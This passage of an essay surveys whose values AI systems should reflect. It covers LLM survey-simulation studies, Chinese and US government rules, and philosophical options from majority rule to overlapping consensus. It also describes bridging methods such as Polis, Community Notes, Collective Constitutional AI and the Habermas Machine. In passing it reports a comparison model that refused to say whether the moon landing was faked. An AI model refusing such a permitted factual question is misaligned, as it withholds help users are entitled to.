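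Models that understate disagreement within countries may also exaggerate how much nationality matters. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested this with World Values Survey data from 63 countries. In three of the four models, country explained more of the variation in simulated answers than in real ones on nearly every question, with a median excess of 9 to 14 percentage points. The models also exaggerated the role of politics in the United States. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles there, but 60% to 69% in the simulated answers. Larger models were no better. To that extent, the simulated answers fit Huntington's account of a world divided by culture better than the real answers do.

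Wang found the opposite. His models made nationality matter too little, keeping about six-tenths of the spread within countries but less than three-tenths of the spread between them. The most likely reason is that both of his models were small, since the smallest model in the study by Chen and colleagues exaggerated the effect of country least. Both studies found that the models misjudged individuals, but their results conflict on whether models in general make countries look too different.

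Some of the loss comes from asking for a single answer. When Chen and colleagues instead asked what percentage of people would choose each option, most of the models came much closer to the real distribution. For the three larger models, the mismatch score for values around the world fell from between 0.27 and 0.38 to about 0.04, where 0 is a perfect match. The models evidently contain more information about disagreement than their single answers show. Training can also bring out some of this information. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model trained on an earlier round of a survey could rank new questions by how much people would disagree about them, although it still underestimated the disagreement.

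A chatbot talking to one person cannot answer her with percentages, and in that case it matters where its information about her comes from. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models profiles of 1,000 survey respondents that listed their continent but not their country. For five models, the profile improved the match with people's answers but also pulled the predictions towards the typical member of each person's group. GPT-5.1 placed 81% of people closer to the centre of their group than they really were, compared with about 50% when the researchers substituted another real member of the group. When GPT-5.1 worked from a conversation with the user about careers or investments instead of the profile, its figure fell to 32%, though the overall match was also somewhat worse. A chatbot that relied on what the woman in Istanbul had told it would therefore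 be less likely to treat her as a typical Turk, but it would not necessarily guess her values more accurately.

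## Choosing between countries, groups and individuals

A developer whose model described every country perfectly would still have to decide whose values to follow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that finding the true moral theory wouldn't settle this either. He starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's observation that reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. Someone who had found the true theory still could not convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful AI would mean imposing it on people who disagreed. Gabriel therefore thinks developers should look for principles that people can accept as fair despite their different beliefs.

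LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. The "whom" could be governments, national majorities, humanity as a whole or individual users. Disagreement within societies weakens the case for some of these choices much more than for others.

### Each government decides

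Some governments already tell AI companies which values to follow. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and democracy. Providers may not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that undermines national unity. They must also take steps to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, faith or sex. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can call for technical measures against it. Companies and universities that use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

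China's new rules for AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. They require training data as well as output to comply with socialist core values, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The new rules don't cover work assistants or services that answer factual questions, but the 2023 measures still apply to them.

The American government has mostly used its power as a customer to influence AI models. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order President Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The only dogma the order names in its definition of neutrality is diversity,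 equity and inclusion. The order doesn't apply to private sales, and vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions they give a model.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), explains how to apply the order, and the Department of Energy (2026) passed on the instructions in a letter the following May. Agencies may ask a vendor whether it trained a model abroad or changed it to comply with another government's rules. The question is sensible because one model often serves many countries, and a change made to satisfy one government can affect the answers that citizens of another country receive. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

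When he signed the order, Trump said that the American people "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Many Americans would agree, but many had voted for the opposite policy. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* describes his view of equity in AI as the inverse of President Biden's. Trump won the 2024 popular vote by less than two percentage points. If "American values" are whatever the federal government requires, a very small number of Americans reversed them.

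Companies have also been willing to adapt, at least in principle. In January 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated in an interview that the company would be open to adjusting its answers for different countries or users, according to Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold*. He said it would stay out of a market only in extreme cases, such as a country that wanted all gay people killed on sight. OpenAI might therefore accept many demands it would prefer not to meet, though Altman's remark was not a policy. The developers' published rules rely more on a common standard. Under OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025, which sets out how its models should behave, models were to present varying cultural perspectives on moral questions, usually without taking a stance, but to say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

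The best reason to let governments decide is that otherwise a company nobody elected often will. Legislatures and courts have already worked out public answers to many moral disputes, and they have procedures for changing those answers. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) proposes a law-first approach to alignment in general.

But Gabriel points out that governing a territory does not give someone the right to decide how people there use AI. Pak-Hang Wong (2020), in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, describes two ways people could use culture to escape an ethical demand. They can say that the local culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or that it has a conflicting one, such as approval of state intervention. Both are claims about what people in the society believe, so anyone there who objects to surveillance is evidence against them. Even if most citizens accept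 surveillance, the government still owes the others a reason for it.

### Majorities in a country and in the world

A developer could follow the majority in each country, as measured by polls, rather than its government. Researchers more or less assume this when they score a model against national averages. In favor of majority rule, Gabriel notes that more people tend to live under rules they have endorsed, and that giving each person one vote treats them as equals. In Poland, a developer who followed the public would give more permissive answers on abortion than one who followed the law.

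On closely divided questions, though, polls can't reliably identify the majority. In Turkey, 51% of adults call abortion morally unacceptable, but a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so either side could be larger. An AI system that gave Turks the majority's answer could change its advice about abortion just because a new poll sampled different people. It would also need frequent updating, because majorities can change, as South Africa's did on homosexuality.

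If equality between people is what matters, it is hard to see why a national border should affect how much anyone's opinion counts. Utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall, give equal weight to everyone's happiness wherever they live. Others would combine everyone's moral preferences. Social choice theory studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, and Gabriel quotes a researcher, Prasad, who calls it "a necessary tool" for alignment because humans do not agree on ethics.

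Gabriel has two objections to simply adding up preferences, and both also apply within a single country. People have preferences about how others behave, for instance in their sex lives, and counting these automatically could take away other people's freedom. People also adapt their preferences to what they have. A woman who has never been allowed to study may not ask to, and a system that took her preferences at face value would help keep her from studying.

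### How much national rules can help

Suppose three countries of equal size have to decide whether chatbots may write erotic stories for adults. In each of the first two, 55% of people want to allow it, and in the third only 10% do.

If each country casts one vote, as at the UN, permission wins by two to one, although only 40% of people overall want it. If each person casts one vote, a worldwide ban wins and overrules that 40%. If each country makes its own rule, the first two allow the stories and the third bans them. This overrules 45% of people in each of the first two countries and 10% in the third, or 33% overall, which is only slightly fewer than under the worldwide ban.

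Now suppose that support is 90% in the first two countries and 10% in the third:

| How they decide | Support of 55%, 55% and 10% | Support of 90%, 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, one vote per country | Allowed, overruling 60% | Allowed, overruling 37% |
| One rule, one vote per person | Banned, overruling 40% | Allowed, overruling 37% |
| A separate rule in each country | Overrules 33% | Overrules 10% |

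National rules do better than a single rule chosen by all the people only in countries where the majority disagrees with the world's majority. The benefit in each of those countries is the size of the majority's lead. In the first case, two of the three countries disagree with the world, each by 55 to 45, so the overall benefit is two-thirds of 10 points, or about 7. In the second case, only one country disagrees, but by 90 to 10, so the overall benefit is a third of 80 points, or about 27. Tailoring rules by country therefore helps roughly in proportion to how far countries differ, provided that their majorities fall on opposite sides. If support were 5%, 25% and 45%, the countries would differ a good deal, but all three would ban the stories, so separate rules would help nobody.

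Giving each country its own answer reduces disagreement much more for some pairs of countries than for others. Suppose a chatbot had to say whether abortion is morally unacceptable. On the figures from Evans and colleagues, counting the two countries in each pair equally, a single answer for Sweden and Indonesia would contradict at least 49% of people, while separate answers would contradict only 6%. For the United States and Turkey, a single answer would also contradict at least 49%, but separate answers would still contradict 48%.

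Counting how many people a rule overrules doesn't measure how much each of them loses. A person who wants the stories can't have them under a ban. If the stories are allowed, a person who disapproves doesn't have to ask for any, though she still has to live among people who do. People also disagree about whether her objection should count as much as the other person's loss.

### No permanent losers

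It also matters whether the same people lose every time. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983) that when divisions cut across one another, no group has to lose permanently, because there is usually another majority it could join.

Imagine a country of farmers, patients and parents, in equal numbers, with money for one project:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
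|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Subsidies | Hospitals | Schools |
| Patients | Hospitals | Schools | Subsidies |
| Parents | Schools | Subsidies | Hospitals |

Farmers and parents prefer subsidies to hospitals. Farmers and patients prefer hospitals to schools. Patients and parents prefer schools to subsidies. Whichever option wins, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative.

Social choice theorists had generally regarded such cycles as a defect of majority rule. Gabriel, too, lists the paradoxes of social choice among the obstacles to combining people's values for an AI. Miller saw an advantage in them. If the farmers lose today, they can look for an offer that will split the winners tomorrow, so they have a reason to stay in politics and accept the result in the meantime. Where divisions reinforce one another, the same 60% can win on religion, money and language alike. The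 results are then stable, but the other 40% don't have the farmers' reason to accept them.

The drawback is that no majority is secure. A policy can change even though nobody has changed their mind, and whoever sets the order of the votes may decide the outcome. People who need to plan ahead, such as teachers or hospital managers, may reasonably prefer a rule they dislike to one that changes every year.

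Miller's argument also depends on the losers getting another chance. A developer that collects opinions once, trains a model on the majority's answers and sells it for years makes a temporary defeat more lasting. Developers do replace their models often, but the losing side cannot make them reconsider. Some minorities also have no prospect of becoming part of a new majority. In Nigeria, 96% of adults call homosexuality morally unacceptable, so gay Nigerians are unlikely to win on that question through a change of alliances and need protection that does not depend on winning votes.

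### The case for national self-government

Countries hold repeated elections, which is a better reason to let them decide than the idea that each has its own values. The citizens of a country share a parliament, courts and newspapers, so those who lose a vote can campaign to reverse it. In the example above, the 45% who oppose the stories in the first country need to persuade a little over 5% of their compatriots. If a company in California had made the decision for the whole world, they could complain to it or stop using its product, but they could not vote to reverse the decision.

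This case for self-government holds even when citizens disagree, because it depends on institutions, such as elections, that let them settle their disputes and reopen them later. It is therefore much stronger for countries where people can criticise the government and remove it. A government that jails its critics can claim to represent national values, but it has taken away people's means of showing that it doesn't.

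*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* warns that global AI rules written without the global South could repeat the colonial practice of imposing one society's customs on another, and argues that regional perspectives should inform such rules. This is harder when people within a region disagree, because someone has to choose which perspectives represent it. But people who disagree with each other may still object to outsiders deciding for them. A feminist and a bishop in Lagos, for example, may disagree about nearly everything and both object to having the matter settled in San Francisco.

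Gabriel finds it appealing to align AI with the principles of justice that each society endorses, but he gives three reasons why this can't be enough. Some widely supported practices are oppressive. Societies that each follow their own decent principles may still conflict. And advanced AI may be a global technology that is hard to divide into national versions, just as the internet has kept its common design despite governments' efforts to localise it.

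The third reason looks weaker than it did in 2020. China's rules have in effect created a separate market with its own requirements, and models change their advice when a user mentions her nationality. The first reason matters most for people on the losing side of a value conflict within their country. They may need a limit on what their compatriots can decide, and that limit can't come from the national majority.

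### Cultures and groups that share values

*Culturally-attuned AI* proposes that AI agents learn values from the culture in which they operate instead of following a universal code. It defines culture as the values, norms and behaviours that a social group shares, which keep changing. This approach is attractive because a system could learn customs that no national survey covers, such as how a particular village treats its guests.

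Whether widows may inherit land is a harder question than how to treat guests. If villagers disagree about it, a system that learns from what most of them do will learn the answer held by those who currently control the land. It will also treat the majority as speaking for the culture, although nobody has announced that decision.

A developer could avoid this by ignoring cultures and grouping people by their answers to value questions. A conservative in Ohio and one in Ankara might then receive the same version of the AI. But Desmet and colleagues found that two people in the same cluster can disagree nearly as much as any two people from the same country, so the clusters are less informative than a developer might hope.

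Clusters also have no elections or courts, so their members have no way to settle disagreements over the group's version. If the developer assigns people to clusters, it risks treating each person as a typical member, as models already do when given a demographic profile. If people choose their own cluster and can leave at any time, the arrangement is hard to distinguish from letting each user decide.

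### Each user decides

The main advantage of individual choice is that a chatbot can serve a person who asks about her own life even when people in her society disagree. The woman in Istanbul who asks about abortion can say what she believes, so the chatbot doesn't need to know what most Turks think. In the three-country example, each person could choose whether to read the stories, and individual choice would overrule only those who wanted to stop others from reading them.

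China and the United States differ on how far to trust users. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value Embedding and Procedural Defence"), compares China's draft rules on AI companions with laws in New York and California. On Xin's account, the American approach treats AI as a neutral tool, lets users decide what kind of relationship they want with it, and intervenes only against extreme dangers such as suicide. The Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable and that designers should build in social values to protect them. The worry about vulnerable users has some merit, even for someone who dislikes the socialist values China has listed. Gabriel observes that people's choices can harm them, for example when they lack information or have an addiction.

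Choices also affect other people. Suppose a father asks a chatbot to help him track his adult daughter's phone so that he can stop her from meeting a man of another religion. Helping him would respect his values and his authority as the user, but the decision concerns her life. A post by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), describes a household robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's, and cannot please all of them all the time. He argues that people are not aligned with one another at any level above the individual, so when a system serves two of them, someone has to decide whose claims come first.

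The usual solution is the philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which Gabriel cites as one way to combine personal choice with fixed limits. People may do as they wish unless they would harm someone else. This works well in the father's case, but it doesn't help settle abortion, because the two sides disagree about whether there is someone else to harm. A rule that leaves abortion to the user looks neutral to people who regard it as a private matter, but people who regard it as killing a child see the rule as favoring the other side.

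Some decisions can't be made separately for each person. A court that uses an algorithm to recommend parole has to apply the same standard to every prisoner, whether or not they agree with it. A school that uses one AI tutor for a history class has to accept some account of the country's past. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accepts that rules could define what users and the rest of society may each claim, but adds that we then have to ask who sets the rules. It suggests that the best answer is likely to involve a fair process of social deliberation.

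### What people would want after reflection

If people's present wishes are confused or selfish, perhaps AI should follow better ones. Gabriel considers a modest version of this idea for individual users, in which a system does what the user would want if she were rational and informed. If she asks for a quick way to lose weight, for example, it steers her away from one that would damage her kidneys. But he notes that a fully informed user could still have cruel aims.

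In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should serve humanity as a whole by following what he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had the characters they aspire to and had matured together for longer. It would then act where those wishes agree.

The best argument for extrapolation is that people today may all be badly wrong about something, and it is the only one of the six answers considered here that is designed to allow for that. Nearly every past society accepted some practice that now looks monstrous, and its majority would have built that practice into an AI. Gabriel shares this concern and says it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to current morality.

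Extrapolation works only to the extent that people would agree after reflection. If disputes about abortion rest mainly on factual errors, or on never having met anyone from the other side, extrapolation could resolve them. If they rest on how people rank values they all understand, as Appiah thinks, reflection might leave both sides where they are and better able to defend themselves. Philosophers have thought carefully about abortion for decades without converging. Americans who follow politics closely tend to hold their side's full set of opinions, so paying more attention does not reliably lead to agreement either.

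If extrapolated wishes still conflict, Yudkowsky's AI would have to either hold back or combine them, so Gabriel places the proposal among those that may need social choice theory. We would then still have to decide whether to give equal weight to countries, people or groups, which would be harder because the wishes would belong to hypothetical versions of people.

Nobody could easily check an AI's calculation of humanity's extrapolated volition, because the people who could correct a mistake are ourselves after a great deal of reflection, and they would not be available. A commenter on Geoffrey Miller's post imagines that an AI calculates it correctly, but that someone in a company's anti-bias department decides the result looks too Western and overrides it with their own idea of what non-Western people want. Developers seem just as likely to make the opposite mistake and accept a result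 as the wisdom of humanity because it matches their own opinions.

### Principles acceptable to all sides

Rawls, by contrast, thought that people with lasting disagreements about religion and philosophy could endorse the same principles for governing their common life, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. A Catholic might support freedom of religion because faith has to be voluntary, and an atheist because the state shouldn't interfere with what people believe.

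Rawls developed this idea for societies whose members disagree, so disagreement within a society is no objection to it. Gabriel asks whether it could work for the whole world and considers human rights the most promising candidate. Some people support them because they consider human life sacred, others because they see a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have a good record of promoting welfare. He cites justifications for them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. This range of support fits the evidence from the Asian values debate, in which Asian activists defended universal rights against their own governments.

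Gabriel observes that people broadly support human rights against violence and interference, but that these rights leave many questions unanswered. Rights to goods such as health care would give AI developers more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern what states owe individuals, so developers would have to work out what those rights require of a chatbot. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, calls the attempt to replace ethics with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights a shortcut that does not solve the problem.

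The UN negotiations support that judgment. Both sides in Beijing appealed to human rights, so people can evidently accept the same rights and still disagree about what they protect. A year earlier, in Cairo, delegates agreed on abortion only by leaving the law to each country. Rawls would probably have called this a modus vivendi, a truce the parties keep because neither can win, and he expected such truces to be less stable than a real consensus. But the Cairo wording has lasted more than thirty years.

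Wong makes the related criticism that advocates of a human rights approach to AI have mostly neglected cultural differences, although human rights theorists have long discussed them. He wants the approach to take account of cultural values, for practical as well as philosophical reasons. This is consistent with his warning about excuses. A government that cites culture to avoid protecting privacy is making an excuse, whereas a Confucian or Islamic argument for privacy gives more people a reason to accept it.

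AI companies and institutions have produced a thin consensus of their own. Gabriel reports a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI that found them converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The reviewers also found that the documents differed substantially over what these words mean and to whom they apply. Nearly anyone can endorse fairness before knowing what it will require of them. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in the debate.

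A developer could still guide much of an AI's behaviour by principles that most sides accept. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, favours conduct that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept. On abortion, this suggests that a chatbot should explain both positions well and not push the user towards either. Most people on each side could probably tolerate that, but the most committed could not, because they think treating the question as open is already a serious mistake. Rawls dealt with such cases by requiring agreement only from reasonable people, which leaves the awkward task of deciding who counts as reasonable.

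Gabriel also considers principles that people would choose without knowing who they were. Rawls called this the veil of ignorance, and *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* says it is meant to stop people from favouring their own position. Someone who might turn out to be a gay man in Nigeria or a strict Muslim in Sweden would want some protection for both. Gabriel thinks people in this position would choose safety and probably some human control over AI, and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off. It is harder to say what they would choose on abortion, since not knowing your own moral beliefs doesn't tell you whether a foetus has rights.

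Gabriel's later work puts more emphasis on how people arrive at the principles. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise two familiar goals for AI: following the user's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that these goals give too little guidance when a system affects many parties, and that they have the wrong kind of justification. For example, a father may want help tracking his daughter and consider the tracking helpful and harmless, but neither goal gives the developer a reason it could offer the daughter for helping him. Gabriel and Keeling hold that developers have to justify an AI's conduct to the people it affects, and that the right principles are those that a fair process produces.

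On this view a country, a culture and a user each have a claim to consideration, but none gets the final word just because it was the unit chosen. The daughter has a claim whether or not she is the customer, and whether or not most people in her country agree with her father. But no such process yet exists on anything like the scale at which people use AI. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarises Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov's argument against the leading methods, including crowdsourcing moral judgments and training models on people's ratings. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, these methods provide neither good enough grounds for thinking a controversial answer correct nor the political legitimacy to impose it.

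## Methods that look for agreement across value divides

Several AI developers and institutes have tried to build a fair process for choosing an AI's principles. Many of them use bridging, which means selecting statements or answers that win approval from groups that usually disagree. The software forms these groups from people's answers, without using their nationality, so the groups match countries only if the answers divide that way. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether value conflicts run between cultures or within them.

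### Polis

Polis is open-source software for consulting large numbers of people online. It became better known after Taiwan's Sunflower Movement used it in 2014 and 2015, and the organisers of a Taiwanese public consultation used it to discuss how to regulate Uber. Gelauff (2026) explains in *It Takes Three to Converse* how it sorts people:

1. The organiser writes some opening statements on the subject.
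2. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit short statements of their own for others to vote on, which the organiser may reject.
3. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Principal component analysis turns each row into a point on a plane, so people who vote alike end up close together.
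4. K-means sorts the points into between two and five groups.

Desmet and colleagues used the same two techniques to split countries by their survey answers. To find agreement, Polis then estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree with a statement, and multiplies these probabilities. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, call the result group-aware consensus:

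consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2) × …

With two groups, this is the chance that two people, one picked at random from each group, both agree. Suppose that two groups of equal size vote on three statements:

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 95% | 35% | 65% | 0.33 | 35% |
| Statement 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 60% |
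| Statement 3 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.45 | 50% |

Statement 1 has more supporters than statement 2, but its product is lower because most of group B doesn't support it. The product still lets strong support in one group make up for weaker support in the other, which is why statement 3 comes first. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses a stricter rule that scores each statement by its lowest support in any group, which would put statement 2 first.

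The groups Polis reports are less reliable than they look, because they depend partly on how it calculates them. Gelauff collected the votes from 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. Polis reported two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations for which he had a count, but it cannot report fewer than two, even where there are no separate camps. Polis also starts each update from the previous groups, so the result depends on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, he got the same number in 70 of 112 conversations and more groups in 33. Another calculation might therefore find more than two camps in a public that Polis divided into two.

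### Community Notes

Users of the social network X can write notes that add context to misleading posts, and rate one another's notes as helpful or unhelpful. X shows a note publicly only if its score is high enough. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the system under its earlier name, gets the score from a model that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous a particular rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The note's intercept, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note beyond what their generosity and viewpoint explain. X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the model learns the viewpoints from whatever best accounts for differences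 in how people vote, so nobody labels raters as liberal or conservative.

Suppose that μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for everyone, and that raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Ninety people from the first camp rate a note 1 (helpful) and ten from the second rate it 0, so its average rating is 0.9. Fitting these ratings requires 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0, which gives an f_n of 0.5 and an intercept i_n of only 0.2, too low for X to show the note. If both camps had given it an average of 0.9, f_n would be 0 and the intercept would be 0.6, high enough for X to show it.

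In this simplified version, the intercept is the midpoint between the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.3. The camps count equally even if one has nine times as many raters. The midpoint lets a high rating from one camp offset a low rating from the other more than Polis's product does, so a note rated 0.95 and 0.35 would score higher than one rated 0.6 by both. The high threshold limits this, because a note needs a midpoint of 0.7 to appear. Since no camp can average more than 1, the other must average at least 0.4.

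The real model also penalises large values when it fits the terms. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the penalty is five times heavier on intercepts than on viewpoints, so the model attributes a note's ratings to general helpfulness only when viewpoint explains them poorly. This slows the system. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty works as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero. Of 529,847 notes that had met every other condition in X's main scoring model, about a third would have appeared if they had received more ratings of the same quality.

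X's model also has only one axis of disagreement, and so only two camps, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes. If that axis mostly separates left from right, the model can't represent a dispute between two countries as a divide. A note about a contested border could then pass as bridging because left-wing and right-wing people from one of the countries both liked it.

### Collective Constitutional AI

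Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran the first well-known experiment in training a language model on principles chosen this way. They used Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to prefer replies that fit a written list of principles. Huang and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults, representative by age, sex, income and region, to propose principles and vote on them in Polis. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive statements.

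Polis sorted the participants into two groups, with about a third in the smaller one. Huang and colleagues kept the statements with the highest group-aware consensus until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% agreement in both groups. This was considerably stricter than majority rule, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of rule by the majority. If everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller one had supported a statement, it would have failed despite having more than 80% support overall.

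They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other model at language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists believe the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public's model more often declined to give an opinion on political questions, so its answers were slightly less like those of Americans of every political leaning. About half of the public's ideas were also in Anthropic's constitution. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

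All the participants were Americans, so their disagreements could not follow nationality, and they mostly agreed. On the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points. The experiment also doesn't show that bridging improved the model, because nobody trained a third model for comparison on the statements with the most votes overall. With so little disagreement, those statements might have been nearly the same as the ones bridging selected.

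### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), writes new statements instead of choosing among those that people submit. Up to five people each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings to pick a winner, with a voting rule that compares the drafts in pairs. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new one.

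The system gives each participant one simulated vote and doesn't group people by nationality or anything else. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports the original experiments, in which 5,734 people in Britain took part. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups disagreed less after discussions that the system mediated, but not after unmediated ones.

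Minority opinions influenced the system's statements roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, and more than proportionally after the round of criticism. This is encouraging, but in a group of five a minority is one or two people, who can each write a paragraph explaining what is wrong with the draft. The experiments also took place in only one country. The mediator was trained to find agreement, and the experiments did not change the values of any chatbot that the public uses.

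### OpenAI's consultation

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to rank four possible replies to each of up to 20 requests. It then had a model rank the same replies by applying the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

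The 80% figure measures agreement with OpenAI's rules, as interpreted by OpenAI's own model. People agree with one another less often than that. If two people each side with the rules in 80% of choices between two replies, and their departures from the rules are independent, they will agree with each other only 68% of the time. OpenAI broke its figures down by section of the Model Spec rather than by country, so they don't show whether the disagreements followed nationality, though it acknowledged "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone".

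The consultation led to changes in OpenAI's written rules. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposals, and internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers also considered risks that participants had not been asked about, such as whether looser rules would make mass political manipulation easier. That is a sensible precaution, but it left the final decision with the company, which did not show participants the final proposals.

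In January 2026 the team published a second dataset from the same study. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains about 15,000 criteria that participants rated or wrote for 986 requests, such as "present both sides" or "take a clear stance". The full version keeps all the usable criteria, about 15 per request, including those that contradict one another. The core version keeps at most four per request, which must be popular and compatible with one another. The team used the criteria to score existing models' replies but did not change any model.

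### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has since taken its consultations worldwide. Its *Democracy and AI* reports six Global Dialogues in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. People in many cultures worried about fairness and misinformation, and wanted AI systems to explain their decisions and let people challenge them. Other preferences differed by region, culture and personal experience. Disagreement therefore followed geography in part, but the organisation's summary doesn't include a measure of how much.

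Meta, Cohere and several governments used the results to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. The Collective Intelligence Project also says that evaluations built with its tools influenced how companies adjusted their models, but it doesn't name a model that behaves differently as a result.

About 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives took part in a separate US consultation on what would make an AI system politically biased. More than 70% agreed across the political groups. Americans may find it easier to agree on what makes an answer to a political question fair than on the question itself.

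### Agreement on vague statements

It is easy to agree that an AI should be respectful, and a procedure that rewards agreement will tend to collect statements like that. Gelauff found that 82% of the statements in his Polis conversations drew more agreement than disagreement. Polis contributes to this through its choice of what to show next. Other things being equal, a statement that ten out of ten people have supported is 121 times as likely to come up as one that all ten have rejected. (A bug made the software show statements evenly between March 2025 and July 2026.)

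Votes don't record reasons either, so support for "the AI should be fair" may be an overlapping consensus, or voters may have different ideas of fairness, as happens with the published guidelines for AI. Asking about particular cases shows which it is. When OpenAI did this, people disagreed on subjects such as sex and politics, as one would expect.

How much people disagree about particular replies also depends on what counts as disagreement. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that people who rated the same reply on a five-point scale disagreed 85.3% of the time, but it counted any difference, even between a 4 and a 5. By that definition, three people who each chose between 4 and 5 by tossing a coin would disagree 75% of the time.

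Tessler and colleagues, who designed the Habermas Machine, also worry about vagueness. They write that if the system simply sought approval from a large group, it might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each, and then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds. People could check the statement at every level. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and it may only move the problem, because a disagreement that the first round smooths over will not reach the second.

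### Groups that can block

Bridging gives small groups a lot of power. With Huang and colleagues' cut-off, about 28% of the smaller group, or roughly one in ten of all participants, could block a statement that everyone else supported. Multiplying the groups' agreement rates also gives each group the same influence whatever its size, so a group of 20 people can block a statement that 980 others want.

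Huang and colleagues regard this protection from the "tyranny of the majority" as a reason to use the measure. That reason is good when the majority wants to impose something on the minority, but less convincing when the minority wants to keep imposing something on others. If a fifth of people object to a rule that chatbots must treat women's career plans as seriously as men's, their refusal blocks the rule, and the formula treats their objection the same as a persecuted religious group's. A developer can put some protections beyond the vote, as human rights are meant to be, but bridging doesn't determine which protections those should be.

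### Countries that vanish from the groups

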